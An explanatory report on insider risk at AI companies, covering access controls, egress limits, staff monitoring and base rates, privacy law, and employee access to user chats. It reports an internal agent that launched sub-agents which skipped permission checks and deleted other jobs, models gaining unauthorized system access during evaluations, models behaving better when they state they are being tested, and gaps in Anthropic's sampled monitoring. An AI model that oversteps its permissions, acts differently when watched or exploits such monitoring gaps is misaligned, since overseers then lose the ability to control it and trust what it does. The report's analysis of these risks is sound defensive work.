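An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights has to identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Her access then expires automatically. An outsider who has stolen her password has neither the key nor the approval. If the employee herself is the thief, she has to deceive a colleague and give a reason that investigators can later compare with what she did.

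The protection depends on how carefully the second person checks each request. Suppose a theft requires five separate approvals. If approvers spot a bad request half the time, the insider has a 3% chance of getting all five. If they spot only one in twenty, her chance is 77%. A teammate who knows whether the stated task exists will catch more bad requests than a manager with 40 requests waiting. Two employees working together can defeat the control.

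Two-party authorization also protects only the assets the company applies it to. Ding took design documents and Li allegedly took source code, so requiring it only for model weights would not have stopped either of them.

### Tools that replace raw access

Most engineers who maintain a model's servers can do their work, such as restarting a machine or finding out why answers are slow, without access to the weights. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* describes how companies build safe administrative tools for this work. Engineers choose from actions that someone has specified and checked in advance, so they seldom need to run arbitrary code on a live machine.

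A company can let researchers study a model's weights through a tool instead of giving them the weight file, which they could copy. For example, a researcher who wants to know how the numbers in one layer are distributed enters the layer and the statistic she wants. The tool checks her permission, does the calculation inside the protected environment, records the request and returns a chart. If the company caps each answer at one megabyte, copying two terabytes through the tool would take two million requests, or about 55 years at 100 requests a day.

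Such tools also protect against careless insiders. A commenter on the essay says that companies guard their live databases mostly because a junior developer could wreck one with one mistaken command. But engineers have to build and maintain the tools, and researchers keep having questions that nobody planned for. A company still needs a way to grant raw access in those cases, preferably with a second person's approval.

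The people who maintain the tools keep wide access too. Another commenter says a common precaution is to keep administrators out of any system that logs their actions or grants permissions.

An internal AI assistant can undermine some access limits if it can read more than the person using it. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), describes a court filing that alleges Alfozan used OpenAI's assistant to look for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. It is not publicly known whether he could have opened the same documents himself. Even an assistant limited to the employee's own permissions makes any unnecessary access much easier to exploit.

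### Approved software and reviewed code

Anthropic also uses allowlisting, which means employees' devices run only company-approved software. This blocks much malware however it arrives, and it keeps an insider from installing a program to move files unnoticed. It doesn't prevent misuse of approved programs. Prosecutors say Ding used Apple Notes, and xAI says Fraiture used AirDrop, both of which come with Apple laptops. Allowlisting also means that researchers, who constantly try new open-source tools, have to wait for someone to approve each one.

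Change management protects code against tampering. In its most sensitive repositories, Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes and assigns critical files to a named team. Every change must carry a cryptographic signature that links it to its author. An engineer who wants to hide a backdoor in training code has to get it past a reviewer, and would find it hard to deny writing it. To save time, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. An insider could still tamper with training data unless the company reviews changes to data in the same way.

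*Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that code review restricts what people change but not what they read. On GitHub, where OpenAI keeps code, read permissions apply to a whole repository, so an employee who can open one folder can open every folder in it.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could therefore see technical details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains no model weights. Both accounts could be accurate if some of the sensitive work is still in the main repository.

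The main repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, AsiaOne reports, but an AI agent can now search all of it. In July 2026, researchers from the security start-up Hacktron reached it through one employee's account but stopped without reading the source code. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania quoted by Plumb, warns against keeping code that needs different levels of protection in one repository. But splitting the code makes work across projects harder, which is why companies combine repositories.

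### How long two terabytes take to leave

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the network, which makes files as large as model weights slow to steal. Copying *S* bytes at *r* bits per second takes 8*S*/*r* seconds. At 100 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a home connection, two terabytes of weights take about 44 hours to copy. A thief who started at six on Friday evening would finish on Sunday afternoon, before most of the security team returned to work. At 1 megabit per second, the same copy takes about 185 days.

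A cap on transfer speed is useful only if somebody notices the transfer before it ends. xAI took 17 days to discover Li's alleged upload. A company that slow would need a cap below about 11 megabits per second to catch a two-terabyte copy in progress. If it took 18 months, as Google may have with Ding, the cap would have to be about a third of a megabit per second.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only 46 days at 1 megabit per second. The cap also has to apply to all routes combined, since ten connections capped at 1 megabit per second each can carry 10 megabits per second in total. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the company also has to control who can plug one into its servers.

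A company can't easily set a low cap on all outgoing data, because it has to send answers to customers. If its models produce a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, customers receive four terabytes of text daily, twice the size of the weights. A company-wide cap of 1 megabit per second would shut down its business. The company can instead set a tight cap where it stores the weights, because little has to leave from there, and let the machines that serve customers send out only answers.

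In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on how fast data could leave its systems preliminary and did not disclose the speeds. It expected to lower them over time until even an attacker who had broken into much of its network could hardly copy the model weights undetected. To set the limits, Anthropic had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which it said helped it detect and respond to attacks. The limits also slow researchers' transfers of large files, such as datasets and experimental results, out of the protected environment.

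A company can also block outgoing connections. Under a "deny-by-default" rule, a machine can connect only to approved addresses, which stops an insider from sending weights straight from a server to her personal storage. Researchers then need approved internal copies of the software they would otherwise download from the internet. Anthropic applied such a rule to its computing clusters in 2026.

An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. It gives the strongest protection against remote theft, but staff have to carry data in and out by hand, and those who do so become a risk. A model on such a system also cannot serve customers over the internet. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and it regarded egress limits as preparation for that.

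### Why the cap does not protect a method

The table applies the same formula to smaller things an insider might take. The sizes are assumptions.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| A large code base | 5 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 11 hours |
| A photograph of a screen | 3 megabytes | A quarter of a second | 24 seconds |
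| A two-page description of a method | 6 kilobytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | A twentieth of a second |

The company would have to limit all its outgoing traffic to one character every 100 seconds to delay the two pages by a week. Even then, a phone photograph of them wouldn't normally cross the company's network, because a phone has its own connection. An insider could also memorize the method and transfer no data.

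Two-party authorization doesn't do much to protect research methods either. It works for weights because few people need to handle the files, and they rarely need to. Researchers use methods every day, and they cannot ask for approval each time they think about one. When someone's permission to read a document expires, they still remember what they read.

The company can make copying riskier by banning phones from certain rooms or by displaying the reader's name across each page on screen. Neither measure prevents an employee from remembering the method and describing it to a rival. The only access control that does is to keep the employee from learning the method.

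### Tents and fingerprint readers at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* summarize that report, so neither independently confirms it. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a specific incident.

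The main change was information tenting, which allows only cleared staff to work on a project or discuss it. OpenAI had already used it in 2024 for o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that the policy also limits discussion of projects in shared spaces. Tenting therefore restricts conversations, which an egress limit cannot do.

Access controls were crude at first. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, though staff later began to receive access to the parts they needed. Suppose a project has ten parts and each member needs three. A single tent gives everyone access to all ten. Separate permissions for each part reduce what a typical member could leak by 70%, but somebody has to keep ten access lists up to date as people move between teams.

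OpenAI also kept its internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, and it air-gapped part of its infrastructure. It tightened entry to its data centers and installed fingerprint readers for sensitive labs. Because employees can't lend their fingerprints, such a reader would have prevented the deception at Google, where a colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was in China. It won't stop someone from following a colleague through an open door. Fingerprint records also need careful protection, because employees can't change their fingerprints if the data leaks.

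These measures left gaps. Fourteen months later, somebody planted a recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room, and it is not public whether that room had a fingerprint reader. Tenting also doesn't stop a microphone from recording a conversation among people who are all cleared to be in the room.

OpenAI has since tightened access further. A quarter of its product engineers took part in a security sprint in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced more restrictions on internet access and on access to model weights in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

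Anthropic had begun a similar effort in April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had returned by early summer. Both companies were adding controls to systems that staff already depended on, which usually takes more work than building the controls in from the start.

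### The objection to compartments

The first objection to compartments is that they slow research. The people who described OpenAI's tents to the Financial Times said the tents made it harder for teams to work together and delayed development. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that relatively open research helps OpenAI and Anthropic recruit staff and encourages creative work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. He was explaining why companies underinvest in security, but the same pressure will push managers to grant exceptions to any rule that delays a launch. Anthropic evidently had exceptions to its own controls in 2025, because it listed reducing them among its next tasks.

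A more serious objection is that compartments can hide safety problems, because fewer colleagues can notice a skipped test. Information can fail to reach the right people even without a formal barrier. OpenAI found that one team had seen warning signs in late May 2026, but the leaders handling a security incident in early July did not recognize their significance. OpenAI did not blame tenting for this, but stricter compartments would make such failures more likely.

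Defenders of compartments reply that only a few assets need them. If 200 of a company's 20,000 internal research documents describe the methods behind its lead, restricting those 200 leaves 99% open, and most researchers would rarely notice. Protecting model weights requires even less secrecy between colleagues, because researchers can study a model's behavior and discuss its faults freely without being able to copy the file.

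That addresses the complaint about speed well, provided the list stays short. The list tends to grow because managers seldom get into trouble for restricting too much but may be blamed for a leak if they restrict too little. A company can counter this by giving restrictions an expiry date as well, so that a document opens to all researchers after six months unless its owner justifies keeping it closed.

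The reply works less well for safety, because the few projects that most need secrecy are often the most capable new models, where an unnoticed mistake could do the most harm. Keeping these projects secret is defensible only if some of the people with access to each one have the job of looking for safety problems. Someone other than the project's leader should choose them, and they need permission to take a concern to specified people outside the group with access. The few extra people who learn about each project add little risk of a leak compared with opening it to the whole company.

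## Monitoring staff activity

Access controls can't stop an engineer from misusing the files she needs for her job. To detect that, a company needs user activity monitoring, which means recording and analysing what staff do on company systems. The records are fairly easy to collect, but it is much harder to pick out one or two thieves among thousands of honest employees. Most of the people the software flags will have done nothing wrong.

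### From a log entry to a decision

Companies already keep many of the logs they need to monitor staff, because they use them to fix faults and stop outside attackers. The sign-in service records who logged in, from which device and roughly where. Document stores and code repositories record who opened, copied or shared each file. Software on company laptops records which programs ran, which drives were plugged in and what was sent to outside addresses. A central system links each person's account names and badge numbers and lists their actions in chronological order.

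Some employers also capture screens, keystrokes or the text of messages, but a program can usually start without this data. For example, if someone sends a four-gigabyte archive to a personal account, the transfer record alone is enough reason to look closer.

The simplest alerts come from fixed rules, such as one that flags anybody who downloads more than 200 restricted documents in a day. An analyst can easily explain why such a rule fired, but it catches only behavior that somebody anticipated, and it applies the same limit to a librarian and an engineer.

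A behavioral baseline compares each person's activity with their own past activity. Suppose the software flags any daily count more than three standard deviations above a person's average. An engineer who opens an average of 20 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 8, has a limit of 44. A colleague who averages 50, with a standard deviation of 15, has a limit of 95. Opening 60 documents in a day triggers an alert for the engineer but not for her colleague. If daily counts followed a bell curve, an honest employee would cross their limit about once in 740 working days. At a company of 5,000, that is still about seven false alarms every day from this one measure. The true number would be higher, because people change projects and prepare for deadlines, which makes unusually busy days more common than in a bell curve.

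An analyst then triages each alert, looking first for an innocent explanation. Sometimes the cause is automated software, such as a backup program whose activity resembles theft. The analyst can close the alert, open an investigation, or watch the account for a fixed period. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* lists duties that include measuring and tuning detection rules and supplying evidence to HR and legal staff. Engineers use triage results to tune the rules. For example, if 40 of last month's 50 alerts came from the same backup program, the engineer changes the rule.

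### Why most flagged people are innocent

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, two of whom are stealing. Each month its software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest employees. It will flag 1.8 thieves on average (2 × 0.9) and about 50 honest people (4,998 × 0.01). The share of flagged people who are guilty is

1.8 / (1.8 + 50) ≈ 3.5%

or about one in 29. The software is quite accurate about each individual, but honest employees outnumber thieves by 2,499 to one, so even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than true ones.

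Rapid hiring increases false alarms. If half the staff are new, and newcomers trigger false alarms three times as often because the software has little history for them, the number of honest people flagged doubles to about 100.

| Assumptions | Thieves flagged | Honest staff flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of thieves, 1% of honest staff | 1.8 | 50 | 1 in 29 |
| Same, but half the staff are new and have three times the false-alarm rate | 1.8 | 100 | 1 in 57 |
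| 100% of thieves, 1% of honest staff | 2 | 50 | 1 in 26 |
| 60% of thieves, 0.1% of honest staff | 1.2 | 5 | 1 in 5 |

Cutting false alarms improves the odds a great deal, while catching every thief barely changes them. In the last row, though, having fewer false alarms means the company misses two thieves in five.

False alerts affect new employees most. At these rates, and if alerts are independent from month to month, an honest new employee has a 31% chance of at least one alert in her first year, compared with 11% a year for an honest veteran. A company that tells managers about every alert would damage the reputation of nearly a third of its honest recruits in their first year.

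Adding a second, separate piece of evidence can help more than improving the alarm. Suppose half of thieves resign in the month they copy files, while 2% of honest staff resign in any month. A thief is then 25 times as likely as an honest employee to resign that month, and if a flagged employee has also just resigned, the chance that she is a thief rises from 3.5% to about 47%. The real figure would be somewhat lower because honest leavers copy files too, but the increase is still large enough that security staff need to hear about resignations promptly.

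Nobody knows the true values of these numbers at any AI company. A company with two thieves can't measure its detection rate, because software that catches only half of all thieves would still catch both a quarter of the time. If there are no thieves this month, the 50 alerts will look much the same.

Analysts may also stop taking alerts seriously. In the first example, an analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 96% of the time. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags on faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Real faults were common there, since a review in the spring of 2026 flagged over 10% of the environments in use. Real cases of theft will be much rarer, so analysts looking for them have even more reason to expect a false alarm. Anthropic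 is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and an insider-risk program could likewise require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second analyst recheck a sample of closed alerts.

### "Eyes on everything"

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic says it is moving toward an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development. It wants to keep complete, centralized records of all critical development activities and have AI analyze them for security threats and for concerning behavior by insiders, both human and AI. The records should also help show that nobody has manipulated a model's training and that training follows the constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave.

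The target date is January 1, 2027. The goal was still listed as open on October 19, 2026, and Anthropic had by then reported progress on several other goals but not this one. In August, thezvi judged that the company was not close to finishing the group of safety measures that includes it. Anthropic has some reason to hurry, because it thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have most of its roadmap goals in place by then.

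AI can review far more activity than analysts can. If 5,000 employees each produce 500 logged actions a day, no security team could read all 2.5 million. A model can also consider context, such as a project ticket that explains an unusual download. This may lower the false-alarm rate, but because few employees steal, even a low rate can flag more innocent people than thieves. If the model wrongly flags 1% of honest staff, someone still has to deal with about 50 innocent people.

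A central record also creates a new target, because anyone who can search it can learn which projects matter and who works on them. Its administrators therefore need closer supervision than most staff. Outsiders know little about how Anthropic will handle this, since parts of the public roadmap are redacted. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that oversees Anthropic's public mission) and all full-time employees can read the unredacted version, so most of the people being monitored can at least learn what the company intends.

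### Gaps that Anthropic has admitted

Anthropic has disclosed more about how it monitors its internal AI agents than about how it monitors people. An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a command line. Agent logs are also relevant to insider risk from staff, because they usually contain the instructions an employee gave.

In mid-July 2026, Anthropic used Claude models to review records of agents' work after the fact, covering some kinds of traffic fully and sampling others, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One monitor read 25% of the potentially impactful actions from the most common coding tools and 0.2% of certain other internal traffic. If a harmful task takes ten actions and the sampling is random, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of them at the 25% rate and a 2% chance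 at the 0.2% rate. ai.rud.is notes that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in traffic that was sampled at the 0.2% rate.

After the monitors flag something, a second stage removes common false alarms and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. This stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi points out that in two cases it also lost most of the true alarms. In the staff example, a filter that cut false alarms by the same factor and kept 40% of true alarms would leave about 0.3 honest people flagged per month. Nearly three-quarters of those flagged would be guilty, but the company would catch only 36% of its thieves.

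Anthropic did not log all staff use of AI. One employee whose use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring record to confirm this. An investigator looking into sabotage by an employee would also have had no such record.

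Anthropic also had a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spend three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in the system. The tester found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. By August 31, the company had extended the after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It was also expanding what it records on individual machines and building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. But according to the August risk report, monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of the most sensitive clusters.

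### How staff react to surveillance

Studies of ordinary workplaces disagree about whether monitoring reduces misconduct. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) followed 392 restaurants that installed theft-detection software at different times, and compared those that had it with those still waiting. Detected theft fell by about a fifth and revenue rose by about 7%. Most of the change came from existing employees behaving differently, rather than from restaurants replacing them.

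*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment in which a call-center company varied how often it appeared to check employees' claims of successful calls. When it seemed to check less, some employees made more false claims, but a substantial share did not change their behavior. Those who cheated more tended to think their employer was unfair or uncaring.

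*Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) suggests that monitoring can increase misconduct. In a survey of more than 100 US employees, those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions or steal equipment. That could mean that employers monitor workplaces where people misbehave, so the researchers gave another 200 employees a set of tasks with a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. The monitored group cheated more. The researchers think surveillance made people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker when people felt fairly treated.

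The kind of monitoring may explain why these results differ. The restaurant software checked for specific forms of theft, so waiters who stole had good reason to expect to be caught. General surveillance with no clear purpose may annoy people without creating that expectation. An insider-risk program that monitors a few sensitive actions, and tells staff which ones, is closer to the restaurants' approach.

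The evidence on trust is weaker. Holland, Cooper and Hecker (2015) surveyed 500 Australian employees and found that electronic monitoring was associated with lower trust in management among manual workers, but not among other workers. AI researchers fall in the second group, but they have unusually good job offers elsewhere and may react by leaving. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples covering 23,461 workers and found that monitoring did not improve performance. Its correlation with stress was 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between workers. Workers had better attitudes toward monitoring that was open and less invasive.

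None of these studies can show whether resentment of monitoring leads more employees to steal, which is the most important question for insider risk. In a company of 5,000 with two thieves, one more would increase the number of thieves by half, but an experiment with 200 people could never detect so small a change. It is still worth explaining to employees what the company records and promising that managers will not use security logs to measure how hard people work, because both precautions are easy to take.

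### Notice and privacy duties

US law gives private employers wide freedom to monitor their own systems, as long as they tell people. The federal Wiretap Act, under which prosecutors charged Alfozan, generally forbids secretly intercepting other people's communications, but allows it if one party consents. Employers usually get that consent through a signed policy. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, so an employee's signature does not cover the person she is calling.

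California's consumer privacy law has applied fully to employees' data since January 2023. It requires large companies to tell staff what kinds of personal data they collect, why, and how long they expect to keep it, before or when collection starts. Employees can ask to see their data or have it deleted, with exceptions that include some security uses. New York requires employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring, have them acknowledge it, and post a notice at work.

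California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 that place further duties on companies that let software make major employment decisions without real human involvement. The duties begin on January 1, 2027, which is also Anthropic's target date. A program would mostly avoid them if an analyst examines the evidence and a manager decides, but it might not if people approve whatever the model recommends.

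Federal labor law also forbids employers to spy on employees who organize a union or act together over pay and working conditions. This matters at companies whose staff circulate petitions. A detection rule that flagged people for discussing unions, pay or working conditions could be illegal even if its designers were looking for leaks.

Monitoring rules are stricter in Europe than in the United States. An employer in the European Union or the United Kingdom must have a legal basis for monitoring, collect no more data than the purpose requires, and assess the risks to staff beforehand if they are likely to be high. Consent is rarely enough, because employees can't freely refuse their employer. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because Romania's courts had not established whether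 the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring went. An AI developer with offices in San Francisco and London therefore can't simply apply its American policy to all staff.

### AI agents with staff-like access

An AI agent that can read the code base, start training runs and send messages has much the same access as an engineer. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that such an agent fits the usual definition of an insider risk because it has authorized access and can use it to do harm, whether or not anybody intended the harm. Most US government rules on insider threats refer to a "person" or to "personnel," so they may not cover AI agents. The memorandum recommends testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and adding controls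 in case the tests and monitoring fail. It is about government agencies, but AI developers face the same problem with their own models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Many controls for employees also work for AI agents. An agent can have its own account, permissions that expire and a rule that a second party must approve sensitive actions. A separate account is especially useful because if an agent works under an employee's name, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them copied a file. Martin and Mercer use four dimensions of trustworthiness for people, and they think all but benign intentions apply reasonably well to AI. They also warn that people may trust a model too much because it is usually right, and so miss a rare but serious falsehood. People can make a similar mistake with a respected,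 long-serving employee.

Motive and deterrence apply poorly to AI agents. An agent has no debts or job offers for investigators to find, and the threat of arrest doesn't deter it as it would an engineer. The memorandum's description of the two kinds of insider risk as "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far, because a company has to respond to them quite differently.

The base-rate calculation also changes, because it treated thieves as a few independent individuals among 5,000 people. If the 5,000 are copies of one model, they share the same training, so a flaw that appears in one copy may appear in all of them under the same conditions. However, the company can put a model through the same situation thousands of times before giving it access, which it cannot do with a job candidate. The results need careful reading, because in simulations from 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*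 found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

A company can also block some actions before they happen. For internal evaluations of unreleased models, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of the test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. A company can block an employee's upload in a similar way, but it usually can't read her reasoning first, whereas some AI monitors read a model's written reasoning. Developers could lose this advantage if they train models on what the monitors find, because the models may learn to hide the signs rather than behave better. Anthropic says it adapted its classifier for training environments to avoid rewarding evasion.

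In 2025 Anthropic had seen no evidence of this kind of misconduct in real deployments. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. An outside test environment mistakenly had internet access, and the models were intentionally run without their cyber safeguards. The models did not have the access that Anthropic staff have, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent would misuse it. The agent that deleted jobs is a closer example, although it probably did so by mistake.

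Privacy law protects people, not agents, so a company can record everything an agent does. But those records will include what employees typed to the agent, sometimes even personal questions, and the company's privacy duties to staff apply to that part. Removing an untrustworthy agent can be harder than removing a person. A company can suspend one engineer while the others keep working, but if it finds a serious flaw in the model behind its agents, it may have to stop all of them at once, along with the work that depends on them.

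## Employee access to users' conversations

An employee who looks up an ex-partner's account and reads their conversations for two minutes won't be stopped by an egress limit or found by a search for bulk downloads. But the company can't lock everyone out of the conversation logs, because some employees have to read them to do their jobs.

### Why staff read chats at all

Chatbot providers store conversations partly so that users can return to them. Investigators read some to look into abuse, because software that flags violent language can't reliably tell a crime novelist from someone planning a crime. Engineers read them to fix faults. If a customer complains that the model ignored half of her spreadsheet, an engineer may need to read that exchange.

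Other employees and contractors read chats to rate the answers for training. Invented questions would protect users' privacy, but real users misspell words, change the subject and paste in half an email without explanation. A model trained only on tidy questions may handle such messages badly.

Providers also face legal demands for users' chats. Police with a warrant may be entitled to a suspect's chats, and chatbot prompts are part of the evidence against Alfozan. Courts can also stop a provider from deleting chats. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in copyright suits by news publishers. That duty ended in September 2025.

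Investigators, raters and engineers need different kinds of access to users' conversations. An investigator needs access to one account for an afternoon and has to know whose it is. A rater needs thousands of exchanges but no names, and an engineer can often work from error logs without reading the chat. If a company gives all of them the same search tool, most of them can see far more than they need.

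### What the terms allow for consumers

OpenAI lets a limited number of authorized employees and outside service providers read consumer chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, help users and fix faults, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Users can opt out of having their chats used to improve models. OpenAI says it logs all access to chats and requires privacy training before anyone can read them.

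By default, Anthropic employees cannot read consumer chats unless the user shares them as feedback, or designated members of the Trust & Safety team need them to enforce the usage rules. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds that if a user allows training on her chats, a small number of employees who work on training may have access to them, after software has removed the link to her user ID.

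Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* tells users that human reviewers, including outside contractors, read some chats to improve Google's services and check for abuse. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside service providers, but it doesn't explicitly promise this for its own reviewers. Google may keep a reviewed chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes her copy.

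A July 2025 version of Meta's *Privacy Policy* allowed "manual review" of users' information in some cases. People who message a business may also be talking to Meta's AI, and Meta says both it and the business can see those chats.

xAI now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. In April 2025, xAI's *Terms of Service* said that "a limited number of" authorized personnel might review chats. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, updated on October 27, 2026, no longer includes those words. The change may make no practical difference, but the consumer terms no longer promise that the group is small. SpaceXSI also gives its purposes as examples, introduced by "including," whereas OpenAI presents its four as the only ones.

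| Company | Who may read consumer chats | Identity removed first? | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Authorized staff and service providers | Not stated | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | Designated Trust & Safety staff; a few training staff if the user allows training | For training, yes; for abuse reviews, not stated | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged |
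| Google | Its own reviewers and service providers | Before chats go to service providers | 18 months by default; up to 3 years once reviewed |
| Meta | Staff and contractors | Partly, by Meta's account | — |
| SpaceXSI | Authorized staff | Not stated | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions |

A dash marks an unknown period. Anthropic announced the five-year limit in 2025, and says the two-year limit applies to chats that its software flags as breaking the rules.

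Private modes shorten storage but don't rule out human readers. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and may still use human reviewers to protect its users and the public. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

The terms also leave out the numbers that would let a user judge her risk, such as how many chats employees open in a month and how many employees can open them, since a "limited number" could mean 20 people or 2,000.

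### What businesses get

Business customers usually get stronger privacy terms. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on business chats. According to Usercentrics, a privacy software company, OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT Enterprise let authorized employees open conversations only to resolve incidents, recover a chat with the customer's explicit permission, or meet a legal requirement.

Google says that, without permission, nobody reviews a business customer's content to train models for use outside that customer's organization. The customer's administrators can choose to keep Gemini app chats for 3, 18 or 36 months.

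SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* likewise rules out training on business data, although the company sometimes offers free credits to customers who agree to such training. The company normally deletes inputs and answers within 30 days. Anthropic deletes business chats from its storage within 30 days of the customer deleting them, but can keep flagged ones for two years, as it does for consumers. Meta's terms for developers who use its Llama models through an API, as ConductAtlas recorded them in May 2026, permit human review to check that developers follow the rules.

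These protections depend on the account rather than on what the user types. A lawyer who pastes a client's contract into her personal account gets the consumer terms, even if her firm pays for a business account on the same laptop. With a business account, the employer's administrators may also have access to conversations. SpaceXSI warns that if someone signs up with a work email address, the employer may be able to monitor and control the account.

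### Contractors who read Meta's chats

In August 2025, Business Insider reported on four contract workers who had reviewed people's conversations with Meta's AI. They had found the work through Alignerr and Outlier, which recruit people to help train AI. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that the chats contained real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some users wrote to the chatbot as if to a friend or romantic partner, and some sent explicit photos. Two of the workers had seen selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*.

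The workers also said they saw unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on similar work for other technology companies. That comparison is based on four people's experience, and other contractors may have found something different. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune that the company deliberately limits what personal information contractors see, but that those on personalization projects may see some of it as part of their work.

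So at least some of this reading was authorized. Removing account names would have done little to protect users' privacy, because users had typed personal details into the chats. Meta is not the first company in this position. Smith recalls that in 2019 the Guardian found that Apple contractors regularly heard very private recordings from Siri, the company's voice assistant.

### OpenAI's review before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

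On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at a school. She then killed herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI confirmed in a letter to a Canadian minister that the account then went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police.

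OpenAI closed the user's account but did not alert the police. She opened a second one, which the company says it didn't know about until after the shooting. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had debated what to do about her chats, which described gun violence. The company concluded that the chats did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities.

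The parties dispute who made the decision. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that victims and their families have sued in California. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Claims Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI executive Jason Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision.

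British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21, 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had asked a court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, no court had tested any of the allegations by then. OpenAI refused the province's request for the shooter's chats. Since nobody has published them, outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

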